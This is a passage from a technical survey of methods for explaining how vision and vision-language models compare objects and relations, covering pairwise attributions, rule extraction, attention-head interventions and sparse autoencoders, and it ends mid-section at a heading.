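Pair scores are easiest to compute for models that measure how similar two inputs are. Such a model turns each input into an embedding, a list of numbers, then multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. Suppose one entry is 3 for each of two animal photographs. In the first, the eye contributed 2 and the ear 1, and in the second the eye contributed all 3. The product 9 then splits into 2 × 3 = 6 for the first eye with the second eye and 1 × 3 = 3 for the first ear with the second eye.

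Eberle, Büttner and colleagues (2020), in *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models*, extend this to deep networks with a method called BiLRP. It runs LRP separately for each entry m of the embedding, in both pictures, and combines the resulting maps:

R_ij = Σ_m R_im × R′_jm

R_im is what part i of the first picture contributed to entry m, and R′_jm is the same for part j of the second. In a ReLU network without bias terms, the pair scores add up to the similarity. An embedding with h entries takes 2h runs of LRP, which is far less computation than tracking every pair of neurons through every layer. The LRP rule has a setting, γ, that gives extra weight to positive contributions. At γ = 0, BiLRP reduces to a pairwise version of gradient times input.

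To test BiLRP on a task with known answers, Eberle and colleagues trained a network to count the matching digits in two six-digit sequences. The network did this almost perfectly, so a correct explanation should link only the matching digits. A baseline, which used only the sizes of the inputs, linked matching and non-matching digits alike. BiLRP with γ = 0 found the matches but added some spurious links with negative scores, and setting γ to 0.09 removed much of that error. This is good evidence that pair scores can recover a comparison. But the test also helped to choose γ, and photographs have no known answers that could be used to tune it.

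On photographs, BiLRP explained the similarity that VGG-16 computes from its last layer of features before the classifier. It linked the eyes of two different birds, the front parts of two planes, and a horse's muzzle to a sheep's head. In one pair, it traced the similarity to a small white calf in a corner, although the large animals seemed the obvious match. The γ parameter fell from 0.5 near the pixels to 0 at the top. This setup resembles the mixed LRP rules that Sixt and colleagues tested on the same network, where they found that the fine detail was fixed. The linked regions are therefore probably more trustworthy than the exact outlines inside them.

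In comparisons of faces, the last layer matched little besides eyes and noses, while an intermediate layer matched much more of the face. Eberle and colleagues suspected that the last layer had lost detail needed to tell people apart. They tested this independently by training simple classifiers on each layer to recognise 605 people. The results supported their suspicion, with an accuracy of 0.62 for the intermediate layer and 0.19 for the last.

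BiLRP is also useful when a high similarity score suggests more ability than the model has. VGG-16 rated two pairs of old astronomical drawings as very similar, although part of each drawing had been rotated. BiLRP attributed most of the similarity to the parts that had not been rotated, which were at the centre in one pair and at the border in the other. The high scores therefore do not show that the network recognises a shape after rotation.

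All these cases compare two images. A relation within one image entered only where the designers built it in. To compare scanned tables of numbers, Eberle and colleagues trained a small network to find single digits, then added a fixed step that takes the minimum of one digit's activation map and a shifted copy of another's. The minimum is high only if both digits appear side by side. We know that the relation is "next to" because people wrote this step by hand. BiLRP then correctly linked digit pairs such as "42" across two tables, even at different positions. VGG-16 features did not distinguish the digit pairs and relied partly on the table borders.

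### Matching an image with a caption

CLIP is a widely used type of model with two encoders, one for images and one for text. It scores how well a caption fits a picture by the cosine similarity of their embeddings, which is a dot product after scaling both to length 1. Moeller, Tilli and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Caption-Image Interactions in CLIP models with Second-Order Attributions*, begin with the same four-way difference as above. Here a is the image, b the caption, r a black image and t a caption made of padding:

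f(a, b) − f(r, b) − f(a, t) + f(r, t)

Neither encoder depends on the other's input, so this difference splits into two calculations of the Integrated Gradients kind:

A_ij = (a_i − r_i) × (Σ_k J_ki K_kj) × (b_j − t_j)

J_ki is the average slope of entry k of the image embedding with respect to image value i, along the line from the black image to the real one. K_kj is the corresponding slope for the text. The scores A_ij sum to the four-way difference, apart from numerical error, and roughly to the similarity itself if the baselines are close to neutral. *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* (2025), a survey, notes that BiLRP has the same form, with LRP scores in place of the averaged slopes.

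After summing, each pair of patch and word has one number. A user can select "cup" in the caption to see which patches matched it, or select a region to see which words matched it.

Moeller and colleagues tested this on photographs with boxes drawn around the objects. For OpenAI's original CLIP on the COCO collection, the highest-scoring patch for an object's word lay inside the object's box in 79.0 per cent of cases, compared with 54.6 per cent for Interaction-CAM, a simpler gradient method. In a deletion test, where lower is better, their method scored 16.33 and deleting in random order scored 20.47. Three of the four other methods did worse than random.

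The scores also show when the model confuses objects. In pictures with two different objects, the link between a word and its own object was positive in 97.1 per cent of cases. The link between the word and the other object was negative in 65.6 per cent, so the model often, but not always, counts a mismatch against the caption. About half of the worst localisation failures came from scenes such as bathrooms and offices, where the same things usually appear together.

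There are two reasons for caution about the locations. First, to save computation, Moeller and colleagues attributed the similarity to the second-last layer of each encoder, where attention has already mixed information between patches. Second, the accuracy of the locations depends on the training data. For a version of CLIP trained on the LAION collection, the patch with the highest attribution fell in the right box 63.3 per cent of the time. After further training on COCO, this rose to 83.2 per cent.

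The experiments provide much less evidence about relations. One replaced an object in the caption with a plausible but wrong one. The similarity fell in 95.2 per cent of 100 hand-made COCO examples, and so did the score linking the changed word to the original object's box. No experiment replaced "left of" with "right of", or swapped the cup and the plate in the sentence. A model that ignored word order could pass all of these tests while linking "cup" to the cup and "plate" to the plate.

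That possibility is realistic. Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Similarity in Vision–Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions*, cite earlier findings that CLIP has trouble with directions and with the number of objects. Their own method, FIXLIP, hides random sets of patches and words, records the similarity each time, and fits a simple formula to the results:

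similarity ≈ e₀ + Σ e_i + Σ e_ij

The sums run over the visible tokens and the visible pairs. Each token stays visible with probability p, and the best fit gives what game theorists call weighted Banzhaf interactions. Setting p above ½ keeps most of the input in view, which reduces the common problem of testing a model on strange, mostly blank pictures. For the two functions at the start of this section, the fitted formula gives f a pair score of 1 and single scores of 0, and gives g a pair score of 0 and single scores of ½. Baniecki and colleagues also prove that adding p times each pair score to the single scores of both its members turns the result back into an ordinary saliency map. With p = ½, this map assigns ½ to each token for both f and g, so it can't distinguish them.

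FIXLIP scores pairs of patches as well as pairs of a patch and a word. A dependence on the cup and the plate together would have to appear in the pairs of patches, which Moeller and colleagues leave out when they explain a caption.

To test whether a method keeps objects apart, Baniecki and colleagues joined four ImageNet pictures into one image and paired it with text naming one to four of the objects. They counted a link as correct if it was positive between a word and the picture of the object it names, or negative between a word and any other picture.

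| Method | One object named | Two | Three | Four |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shapley values (single scores) | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.37 |
| FIXLIP, p = 0.7 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Moeller and colleagues | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.92 |

Random scores get 0.25. The decline of the Shapley values is almost inevitable, since one score per patch cannot show which word the patch goes with. It is less clear which of the two pair methods is better. FIXLIP did better when Baniecki and colleagues inserted and deleted tokens, and they think the other method did worse because it doesn't score single tokens or pairs within the image or within the text. In one example, FIXLIP also revealed an error that no outline of an object would show. The strongest link was between the word "doll" and a patch of the image that read "dollar".

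### What pair scores cost

The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of tokens. A CLIP model with 196 patches and a 30-token caption has 226 single scores and 25,425 pair scores. Baniecki and colleagues suggest two ways to reduce the number of pairs. Computing only the pairs between a patch and a word leaves 5,880, but omits all pairs of patches. Keeping only the 72 tokens with the highest single scores leaves 2,556, but a patch with one strong positive pair score and one equally strong negative one can have a single score near zero and be excluded before its pairs are computed. Even with a sampling scheme that cut the model's running time about twentyfold, they used roughly two million combinations of masked image and masked caption per explanation, and faithfulness still declined as the number of tokens rose.

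Pair scores are also awkward to draw, because each pair needs its own line, whereas a saliency map fits over the picture. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024) describes the usual compromise for BiLRP, which is to pool pixels into patches and leave out the lines that are close to zero. Even with patches of 8 by 8 pixels, two small images of 128 by 128 have 65,536 possible lines between them. The other option is to select one word or region and colour the rest by their links to it. The result looks like an ordinary heatmap and is easy to read, but the user has to know which word or region to select.

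More fundamentally, a pair score has only a size and a sign, so it doesn't identify which relation the model used. Suppose one model answers "yes" if the cup is left of the plate, another if they have the same colour, and a third if they touch. If all three relations hold in a picture, and removing either object changes the answer to "no", the cup and plate get a pair score of 1 in every model.

Captions add a further difficulty, because whether "left" is correct depends on the word, the cup and the plate at once. The simplest model of this dependence is the product x₁x₂x₃. The pair score of the two objects is 0 when the word is hidden and 1 when it is visible. A method limited to pairs can only divide this three-way dependence among the three pairs. Scoring triples directly would require about 1.9 million scores for the 226 tokens above, and Baniecki and colleagues leave interactions among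 more than two tokens to future work.

Sometimes the model may contain no relation to explain. *Relational Visual Similarity* (Nguyen, Mo and colleagues, 2025) examines what widely used similarity models treat as alike. In its example, people can see a row of matches at successive stages of burning as similar to a banana at successive stages of ripening. Each model retrieved the most similar picture from a collection of 28,000, and GPT-4o rated the relational similarity from 0 to 10. CLIP averaged 5.91, DINO (an image encoder trained without captions) 5.14 and LPIPS, a measure of perceptual similarity, 4.56. The judge is also a model, so the exact scores are open to some doubt, but a pair explanation that links only objects and textures may well be accurate for such models.

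To fix this, they trained a vision-language model on about 100,000 images whose captions describe the pattern without naming the objects, such as "transformation of {subject} over time". The model again outputs a similarity between two vectors, so one could in principle compute pair scores for it. These scores might link the first match to the unripe banana, but the phrase "over time" would still have to come from the caption.

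### Rules about located concepts

Finzel, Hilme and colleagues (2024), in *Telling More with Concepts and Relations*, do name the relation. Their method, CoReX, explains how a convolutional network separates two classes, such as teapots and vases. A variant of LRP traces the part of the decision that passes through one filter of the last convolutional layer and finds the pixels where that filter mattered. Finzel and colleagues treat each filter as a concept, such as "spout". For every picture, CoReX keeps the concepts with enough relevance, draws a polygon around each one's region, and works out the spatial relations between the polygons. "Left of", for example, means that the centre of one polygon lies to the left of the other's. The fixed list of relations also covers compass directions, overlap, containment, closeness and lying between two things.

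A program called Aleph then searches for logical rules that hold for all the pictures the network put in the target class and for none of the others. It learns from the network's answers, whether or not they are correct. One resulting rule can be that an object is a teapot if its spout is to the right of its handle. This is much closer to explaining a relation than a coloured cup and plate, but, as Finzel and colleagues acknowledge, it fits only teapots that face right.

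The synthetic test, Picasso, uses frontal faces. The eyes, nose and mouth are in their natural places in one class and shuffled in the other, so the classes differ only in how the parts are arranged. The medical test, PathMNIST, contrasts small images of cancerous and healthy colon tissue. In both tests, the rules matched the network's output on 99.8 per cent of the test pictures. This figure is less impressive than it sounds, because Aleph apparently learned a separate set of rules from the test pictures themselves, and it can store a picture that no rule covers as a special case.

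Finzel and colleagues also switched off filters in the network and measured the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is 1 for a perfect classifier. They first switched off the filters whose relevance was too low for the rules to use, then also the filters that appear in the rules.

| Pictures | Filters in the rules | F1, low-relevance filters off | F1, rule filters off as well |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
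| Picasso, training | 44 | 0.992 | 0.299 |
| Picasso, test | 31 | 0.992 | 0.669 |
| Teapots and vases, training | 10 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| PathMNIST, training | 6 | 0.987 | 0.987 |
| PathMNIST, test | 7 | 0.937 | 0.937 |

The network clearly depended on the filters in the rules for the faces, but not for the tissue. For the tissue, switching off the supposedly irrelevant filters had already lowered the test score from 0.971 to 0.937, and removing the filters in the rules didn't change it further. Other filters may have carried the same information, in which case the rules describe one of several sufficient sets of evidence. Switching off an equal number of relevant filters outside the rules would have helped to show how special the chosen ones are.

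The tissue rules are also hard to interpret. The most widely applicable one classifies an image as cancerous if concept 1097 is to the bottom right of concept 247, and it covers 213 of the 250 cancerous training images. A tissue sample on a slide has no natural top or bottom, so this direction probably has no medical meaning. Another rule requires only that concept 110 be present, and it covers 197 of the 250 without using any relation. The concept numbers are filter indices, so somebody has to look at example images and decide what, if anything, each filter represents.

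CoReX assumes that each filter responds to one thing, located where the filter's relevance falls. It can find only the relations on its list, and it computes them from the polygons after the network has finished. A rule about the spout and the handle can therefore be true of every picture called a teapot even if the network checks only for a spout. Switching off the "spout" filter tests the concept, but testing the relation would require moving the spout and seeing whether the classification changes. The Picasso dataset comes closest to testing a relation, since the network can't separate the two classes without using the arrangement of the facial features. But in aligned frontal faces, the network could separate them by checking that the mouth is near the bottom of the picture, without relating it to the nose.

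Very different rules can reproduce the same answers from the network. On the PathMNIST training images, a second rule-learning program, Popper, reproduced every answer with rules that used 3 concepts when its search began with concepts, and 176 when it began with relations. Aleph had also reproduced every answer, with rules that used 6 concepts. We therefore cannot choose between these explanations by checking whether they agree with the network. Finzel and colleagues are somewhat encouraged by the results for teapots, where both programs produced rules about handles, spouts and lids.

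Four bird experts ranked explanations of how a network separates similar species, and preferred heatmaps together with verbal rules to either alone. They also gave high ranks to official species descriptions, which contain no information about the network, so the ranking measures how plausible an explanation is. The experts' agreement was 0.70 for sparrows but only 0.18 for blackbirds, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

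## Judging whether two objects are the same

A rule inferred from a network's answers can hold for every picture even if the network does not use it. Tracing a single relation through the network's layers, and changing the internal state along the way, can show what the network does use. *Beyond the Doors of Perception* (Lepori, Tartaglini and colleagues, 2024) does this for the same-different judgement, in which a vision transformer classifies two objects as matching or not.

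### Two tasks built from coloured shapes

Each picture in the simpler task shows two small objects on a white background. Each object has one of 16 shapes and one of 16 colours, which gives 256 possible objects. The answer is "same" only if both shape and colour match. Lepori and colleagues trained the networks on 6,400 such pictures, half of them "same". They added noise to the colours so that no two objects had identical pixels. They also fitted each object into a single patch or a block of four, so they knew which tokens belonged to it.

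The harder task, relational match-to-sample, has two pairs of objects in each picture. The answer is "same" if the objects match within both pairs or within neither. Two red stars and two blue circles count as "same", even though the stars look different from the circles. The network has to determine whether each pair matches and then compare the two results, which children under six find difficult.

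Most of the networks had learned from large image collections before this training. The table gives their accuracy on new pictures, where guessing would score 50 per cent. The rendered scenes show pairs of realistic 3D objects on a tabletop, and the networks had no training on them.

| Earlier training | Two objects (%) | Two pairs (%) | Rendered scenes (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CLIP (images with captions) | 99.3 | 98.3 | 93.9 |
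| DINOv2 (images without captions) | 99.5 | 98.2 | 48.0 |
| ImageNet labels | 97.5 | 89.3 | 53.0 |
| MAE (filling in hidden patches) | 98.0 | 93.4 | 52.4 |
| DINO (a smaller predecessor of DINOv2) | 95.6 | 87.7 | 50.9 |
| None | 80.5 | 50.1 | 49.9 |

### Attention within objects, then between them

These networks have 12 layers, numbered from 0, with 12 attention heads in each. For every head, Lepori and colleagues measured the fraction of attention from an object's tokens that went to tokens outside that object, averaged over 1,000 pictures. A head scores near 0 if an object's tokens attend mostly to each other, and near 1 if they attend mostly to the rest of the picture.

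In the CLIP network, attention heads that work within objects dominate the first six layers and peak at layer 3. Lepori and colleagues call this the perceptual stage. Next comes the relational stage, in which tokens of one object attend to tokens of the other. This attention peaks at layer 6 in the simpler task. In the harder task, it peaks at layer 5, and attention between the two pairs peaks afterward. After layer 6, nearly all the attention leaving the objects goes to background tokens, even though the background is blank. Lepori and colleagues suspect that the network uses some of these tokens as register tokens, which other researchers had found in vision transformers.

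DINOv2 shows the same sequence a little less clearly, and the ImageNet network follows it only loosely. The MAE and DINO networks mix both kinds of attention throughout, and the network without pretraining has almost no heads that attend within objects.

The accuracies don't support the conclusion that a network needs the two stages to judge sameness. The MAE network is 98.0 per cent accurate without them, and DINOv2 does no better than chance on the rendered scenes even though it goes through both stages.

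There is better evidence that the stages help a network to learn. Lepori and colleagues trained new networks from scratch on only 32 of the 256 objects and added one or both of two penalties to the training loss. One rewarded attention within objects in layers 3 to 5 and between them in layers 6 and 7. It raised accuracy on the simpler task from 76.5 to 93.9 per cent. The other pushed shape and colour into separate halves of each token at layer 3, and raised accuracy to 94.6 per cent. On the harder task, where the attention penalty also rewarded attention between the pairs in layers 8 and 9, neither penalty alone raised accuracy much above chance. Together they raised it to 94.1 per cent, although accuracy was only 77.4 per cent on combinations of shape and colour that were not in the training data.

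### Changing a colour inside the network

Attention patterns show which tokens exchange information, but not what the information is. Lepori and colleagues therefore used distributed alignment search, copying parts of the network's internal state from one picture to another. They looked for a subspace (a set of directions in a token's vector) that holds one property, such as colour.

Suppose a token has only two numbers, and that their sum encodes colour while their difference encodes shape. One object has the token (3, 1), with sum 4 and difference 2. Another has (5, 1), with sum 6 and difference 4. To give the first object the second one's colour, we need a token with sum 6 and difference 2, which is (4, 2). Copying either number on its own would not work, because neither holds colour by itself. In general,

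h_new = h_base + RᵀMR(h_source − h_base)

where h_base is the token to be changed and h_source is the token to copy from. The matrix R rotates the vector to new axes, M is a diagonal matrix of ones and zeros that selects some of those axes, and Rᵀ rotates the result back. The search learns R and M by trying to make the copied property change the network's answer.

For example, the base picture might contain an orange object and a brown object of the same shape, so the correct answer is "different". The source picture also contains a brown object, and its correct answer is also "different". Copying brown from the source into the orange object's tokens should change the answer to "same". If the search had instead found where the network stores its answer, copying the stored answer would leave the output at "different".

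In the CLIP network, these swaps worked for both shape and colour in the early layers, so the network stores the two properties separately and uses them in its judgement. From layer 5 onwards, the swaps did no better than chance, apparently because the network had already compared the objects. As a control, Lepori and colleagues copied from the wrong object in the source picture, which changed the answers no more often than chance.

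They then used the subspaces to test how general the comparison is. They gave both objects the same invented colour vector, which should produce the answer "same" if the network can compare any two vectors. This worked best when they made the vector by adding the colour vectors of two real objects, and somewhat less well when they averaged them. Vectors with each number drawn from the range found in real objects' vectors had limited success, and completely random ones had none. The comparison therefore doesn't rely only on memorising the 256 objects, but it works only on vectors fairly similar to theirs.

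### A direction for "same"

In the harder task, the network needs some internal record of whether each pair matches. Lepori and colleagues trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes the tokens of a pair and predicts "same" or "different". The probe's weights give a direction in the space of token vectors for each label. When they added the "different" direction to the tokens of a matching pair at layer 5, the network processed the pair as if it did not match. Adding the "same" direction to a pair that already matched had little effect.

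The same two directions worked for pairs of any shape and colour, which is strong evidence that the CLIP network has an abstract representation of sameness. DINOv2 gave similar results. The intervention worked much less well in the ImageNet, MAE and DINO networks, so a network can do this task fairly well without one general direction for "same".

After layer 5, the probe could still decode the same-or-different judgment from the object tokens almost perfectly, but changing the judgment in those tokens no longer reliably changed the network's answer. The network had probably copied the judgment to other tokens by then.

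### Where this leaves the pixels

We can therefore locate "same" quite precisely in the CLIP network. Specific layers store the objects' shapes and colours, specific heads connect the objects, and at layer 5 a direction in the pair's tokens encodes whether they are the same. But this does not give "same" its own location in the image. As with the T and the L in *XAI-TRIS*, a perfectly faithful attribution map could highlight both objects whether the network classifies them as "same" or "different".

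An activation map of the "same" direction would be more informative at layer 5, where it should be bright on a matching pair and dim on any other. But the user would have to read the answer from the brightness, because the location is the same whether or not the objects match. In later layers, if Lepori and colleagues are right about the register tokens, the direction may be active over blank white background. The pixels there played no part in the comparison, and a user who saw them highlighted might well think the network was broken.

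*How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024), a review of studies with human users, concludes that saliency maps alone help little when knowing where something is does not tell people what it is. Sameness is an especially clear case, since the user can already see where the two objects are.

### Matching patterns in vision-language models

The networks above have a single task and give one of two answers. *Matching Object or Relation?* (Minegishi, Furuta et al., 2026) tested vision-language models on a different form of relational match-to-sample. The model is given two sample pictures that share a made-up name, such as "XXX", and must select which of two other pictures is also an XXX.

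Each sample contains three objects in a row, for example small, large and small, with circles in one sample and triangles in the other. One candidate, the relational match, shows the same pattern with squares in new colours. The other, the object match, reuses objects from the samples but breaks the pattern. Colour and size can each follow one of five patterns, such as all the same or only the middle one different, so there are 25 relations. Minegishi and colleagues used 729 trials and showed each with the candidates in both orders, so a model that always answered "A" would score 50 per cent.

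Neither candidate is strictly wrong, so the relational rate (the percentage of choices that were relational matches) measures a preference. The table shows this rate for some of the models, first when they had to answer immediately and then when the prompt asked them to think step by step in text.

| Model | Direct answer (%) | After reasoning in text (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0 | 99.8 |
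| GPT-5.4-mini | 32.2 | 83.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42.5 | 99.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 26.3 | 83.6 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 74.3 | 97.9 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 99.7 | 100.0 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 50.0 | 49.5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 89.3 | 85.3 |
| InternVL3-8B | 28.9 | 51.7 |
| InternVL3-38B | 100.0 | 98.8 |

Larger models mostly prefer the relational match, while several smaller ones prefer the object match, which contains the familiar objects. The preference also depends on the pictures. Showing 20 objects per picture instead of two raised InternVL3-14B's rate of choosing the relational match from 10 to 83 per cent. Randomly varying the objects' colours and sizes lowered Gemma-4-E4B's rate from about 75 to 50 per cent when the variation was strongest. The objects in the relational match also all had the same shape, as they did in the samples. Giving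 the object match a single shape too changed the rates of six models by less than two points, so those models did not rely on this feature.

### Similarity by object and by relation

To see how the preference arises, Minegishi and colleagues compared the internal states at the last token of each of the four pictures, at every layer. They correlated the six pairwise similarities with two ideal patterns. In one pattern the relational match resembles both samples, and in the other the object match does. All other similarities are low in both patterns.

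In Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.5-9B, the early layers fit the object pattern and the later ones fit the relational pattern. The switch happened about 45 per cent of the way through the 4B model and 30 per cent of the way through the 9B model. Minegishi and colleagues describe this as a competition between an object circuit and a relational circuit, using "circuit" loosely to mean layers and heads that measurably affect the choice.

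Part of this competition comes from the measure itself. The two ideal patterns correlate at −0.5, so a layer that fits one perfectly must score −0.5 on the other. The similarities also do not reliably predict what a model will choose. Qwen3.5-0.8B fits the object pattern at every depth but chooses the object match only half the time.

### Copying and removing heads

Interventions give more direct evidence. Minegishi and colleagues ran Gemma-4-26B twice on the same trial, swapping the order of the candidates. They copied the output of one attention head at a time from one run into the other, at the point where the model gives its answer, and measured how the odds of "A" over "B" changed. Most heads had almost no effect. Head 12 in layer 28, near the end of the network, contributed most to choosing the relational match, and copying its output lowered the log-odds of that answer by 1.02. Head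 11 in layer 12 contributed to choosing the object match. In each of five other models from three families, the strongest relational head was also in the second half of the network.

They then set the output of the relational heads to zero. The model's relational rate on 60 direct answers fell from 100 to 86.7 per cent without the strongest head, and to 50 per cent without the strongest three.

This shows that direct answers depend on these heads, but not that the heads compute the relation. The relational answer is a different letter in each run, so a late head that only passes on "A" or "B" would have the same effect, and a model without it would also drop to 50 per cent.

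The check on ARC-AGI-1 shows that the relational heads do more than choose between two letters. In these puzzles, the model sees pairs of coloured grids that follow a hidden rule and must write the next grid as rows of numbers. Removing the three relational heads reduced the share of correct cells more than removing three random heads did, both in Gemma-4-26B (66 puzzles) and in Gemma-4-31B (80 puzzles, with that model's own relational heads). The heads could still matter for some general reason, since Minegishi and colleagues selected them for their large effect and compared them with heads picked at random.

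*Seen but Unsaid* (Zhang, 2026) used a stricter comparison, in which models had to find which of four shapes in one picture was an exact copy of a marked shape in another. Qwen3-VL-8B encodes each picture separately, so it can only compare them in its language model, where Zhang found 32 attention heads that connect matching shapes. Spreading these heads' attention evenly over the other picture reduced accuracy from 41.2 to 24.0 per cent, about the level of guessing. The same change to other sets of heads reduced accuracy by at most 3.6 points, even when those heads normally directed as much attention to the other picture.

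Zhang also found that, on photographs, the tokens of the correct candidate and the wrong ones all attended mostly to the marked reference point. Much of this attention followed the marker itself. A map of it would highlight the reference point whichever candidate the user selected, without showing which one matched.

### Doubts about learned subspaces

Distributed alignment search trains its subspace to change the answer, so it may find a subspace that does this effectively instead of the one that normally holds colour. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) shows how this can happen in language models. Suppose copying a whole internal state moves the output by 1, with one part of the state moving it by 3 and the rest by −2. A search that rewards large effects will select the part that moves it by 3, and a researcher may conclude that this part carries the concept especially well.

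Tanyel and Ayvaz often found effects larger than that of the whole state when they trained the search with cross-entropy, the usual objective. Most of the excess disappeared when they trained it to match the effect of the whole state instead. Lepori and colleagues also used cross-entropy, so the success rates of their swaps may be somewhat too high. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) raises a related worry, that the mapping may itself learn part of the task.

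Some of the results are hard to explain this way. Lepori and colleagues trained a separate search for every layer, and a method that could always find some way to change the answer should also have succeeded after layer 5. The evidence for the "same" direction is stronger, because the probe was trained to read the tokens, not to change the output.

Any intervention can put the network into a state that it would never reach by itself, and *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) examines this problem. In Zhang's experiments, completely blocking the 32 heads' attention to the other picture reduced performance by 17.4 points, but it also made the size of the internal state abnormal in about half of the cases. In the remaining cases, performance fell by only 3.1 points. Spreading the attention evenly avoided most of this problem and still reduced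 performance by 18.0 points in cases where the size was normal. The heads therefore do matter, but blocking their attention was a poor way to show it.

A judgement of "same" can also be readable inside a model without affecting its answer. On the same shape-matching task, a probe at the position where Qwen3-VL-8B gives its answer identified the correct match 64 per cent of the time, while the model itself answered correctly only 41 per cent of the time. Removing or amplifying the component that the probe had read changed accuracy by at most 0.2 points. Finding "same" inside a model therefore helps explain its answer only if changing what was found also changes the answer.

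### From simple shapes to other pictures

Simple shapes make these experiments possible, but the results may not carry over to other pictures. Of the six networks in the first table, only the CLIP one could do the task on the rendered scenes. The evidence for the relational heads comes from an equally narrow test. When Minegishi and colleagues made the number of objects the shared relation, Gemma-4-26B's relational rate fell from 99.7 per cent on the original patterns to 57.0 per cent, and GPT-5.4's fell from 100 to 82.5 per cent.

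A model can often recognise what photographs show, so they are not necessarily a harder test of comparison. *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?* (Qiu, Meurer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could tell if one picture was a rotated version of another. GPT-5.2 was right for 99.5 per cent of photographs but 75.6 per cent of handwritten characters, many of them from rare scripts. The rotation angles differed between the two sets, so the figures are not strictly comparable. Still, a model that recognises a guitar in one photograph and a dog in the other can answer "no" without comparing their shapes.

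### Reasoning in text

A model may not need its relational heads when it reasons in text. Without its three strongest relational heads, Gemma-4-26B dropped to chance when it answered directly, but it chose the relational match in all 60 cases when Minegishi and colleagues let it think step by step. They leave open how it does this. The intact models whose reasoning they inspected described the pattern in the samples and then looked for it in the candidates.

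*VLMs Need Words* (Shahgir, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that reasoning in text works best when the objects have names. It raised the accuracy of Qwen3-VL-2B in matching familiar shapes, such as stars and circles, from 54.1 to 97.3 per cent. But it lowered the accuracy of the larger Qwen3-VL-8B in matching random squiggles from 57.1 to 37.7 per cent, because the model described the squiggles wrongly and then relied on its descriptions.

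Shahgir and colleagues also attribute the gap between what these models represent and what they answer to missing names. Zhang disputes this, having found similar gaps in direct answers from Qwen3-VL-8B of 21.3 points for squiggles and 19.0 for familiar shapes. Both findings can be right, since a name may help a model reason in text without helping it use a match it has already found internally. When a model reasons in text before answering, its answer can depend on a wrong description of a squiggle, and a saliency map that correctly highlights the squiggle would not reveal the mistake.

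## Learned features that fire away from their cause

Lepori and colleagues suspected that their same-different networks used tokens over blank background to store information about the objects. Anyone who named a feature in those tokens from its activation map would probably call it a detector of empty white space. Yet researchers have long named features this way, and it worked fairly well in convolutional networks.

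### Naming a unit by where it fires

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, turned this practice into a score. They combined several collections of labelled pictures and tested every unit of a convolutional layer against 1,197 concepts, including objects, parts, materials and colours. For each unit k, they found the activation level that it exceeds at only 0.5 per cent of all positions. They then enlarged its activation maps to the size of the pictures and kept the area above that level. If M_k(x) is this area in picture x and L_c(x) is the area labelled with concept c, the score is

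IoU = Σ |M_k(x) ∩ L_c(x)| / Σ |M_k(x) ∪ L_c(x)|

where both sums run over the pictures. This intersection over union is 1 if the two areas always coincide and 0 if they never overlap. Bau and colleagues counted a unit as a detector of its best-matching concept if the score was above 0.04. Two areas of equal size pass if they share about 8 per cent of their area.

*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) criticises this cutoff as very low and notes that even the best examples reach only 0.30. Scores are low partly because of how they are calculated. If a unit marks 0.5 per cent of all positions and a concept fills 5 per cent of them, the score can't exceed about 0.1. The paper's other objection, which is harder to answer, is that overlap doesn't show that the network uses the unit to recognise the concept, since removing the unit might change nothing.

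Still, the labels capture something real. Human raters accepted 71 per cent of the automatic labels for interpretable units in the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, compared with 91 per cent of labels written by people. When Bau and colleagues mixed the layer's 256 units by a random rotation, which preserves all the information, they detected 80 per cent fewer distinct concepts. Concepts therefore line up with single units more often than with arbitrary directions.

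The method assumes that a feature represents what is in the image at the place where it fires. This assumption is fairly safe in a convolutional network, but less so in a vision transformer, where attention lets every token use information from the whole image from the first layer onwards.

The labels also omit relations. Bau and colleagues merged labels that differed only in words such as "left" and "top", so the pixels of a "left front cat leg" counted as "cat" and "leg". A unit that responded only to left legs would have been called a leg detector.

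### Sparse autoencoders

A single unit often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers now usually look for features as directions in a token's vector. The most common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild the vector from a few active features. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, describe the basic version:

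z = ReLU(W_enc(h − b)), ĥ = W_dec z + b

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ_k z_k

Here h is the token's vector, ĥ is its reconstruction, and z contains one activation for each feature. z has many more entries than h. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature, and b is a learned offset. The loss penalises reconstruction error and, with strength λ, total activation.

Suppose h is (1.2, 1.6), b is zero, and the features have the directions (1, 0) for "round", (0, 1) for "white" and (0.6, 0.8) for "plate". Activating "round" at 1.2 and "white" at 1.6 rebuilds h exactly, and so does activating only "plate" at 2. The total activation is 2.8 in the first case and 2 in the second, so the penalty is smaller when "plate" is used alone. Other versions drop the penalty and keep only the k largest activations.

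To find out what a feature represents, researchers usually collect the images that activate it most, draw its activation map over each one, and look for what the bright areas have in common. This works only if the feature belongs to an image patch. Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, trained autoencoders on DINOv2's class token, which doesn't correspond to any location in the image. In layer 36, they found 90 features that each responded to all the ImageNet classes in some larger group, such as whales or woodwind instruments, and to no others. They had to use an attribution method to show what in the image activated the whale feature.

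### Features that fire everywhere except on the rabbit

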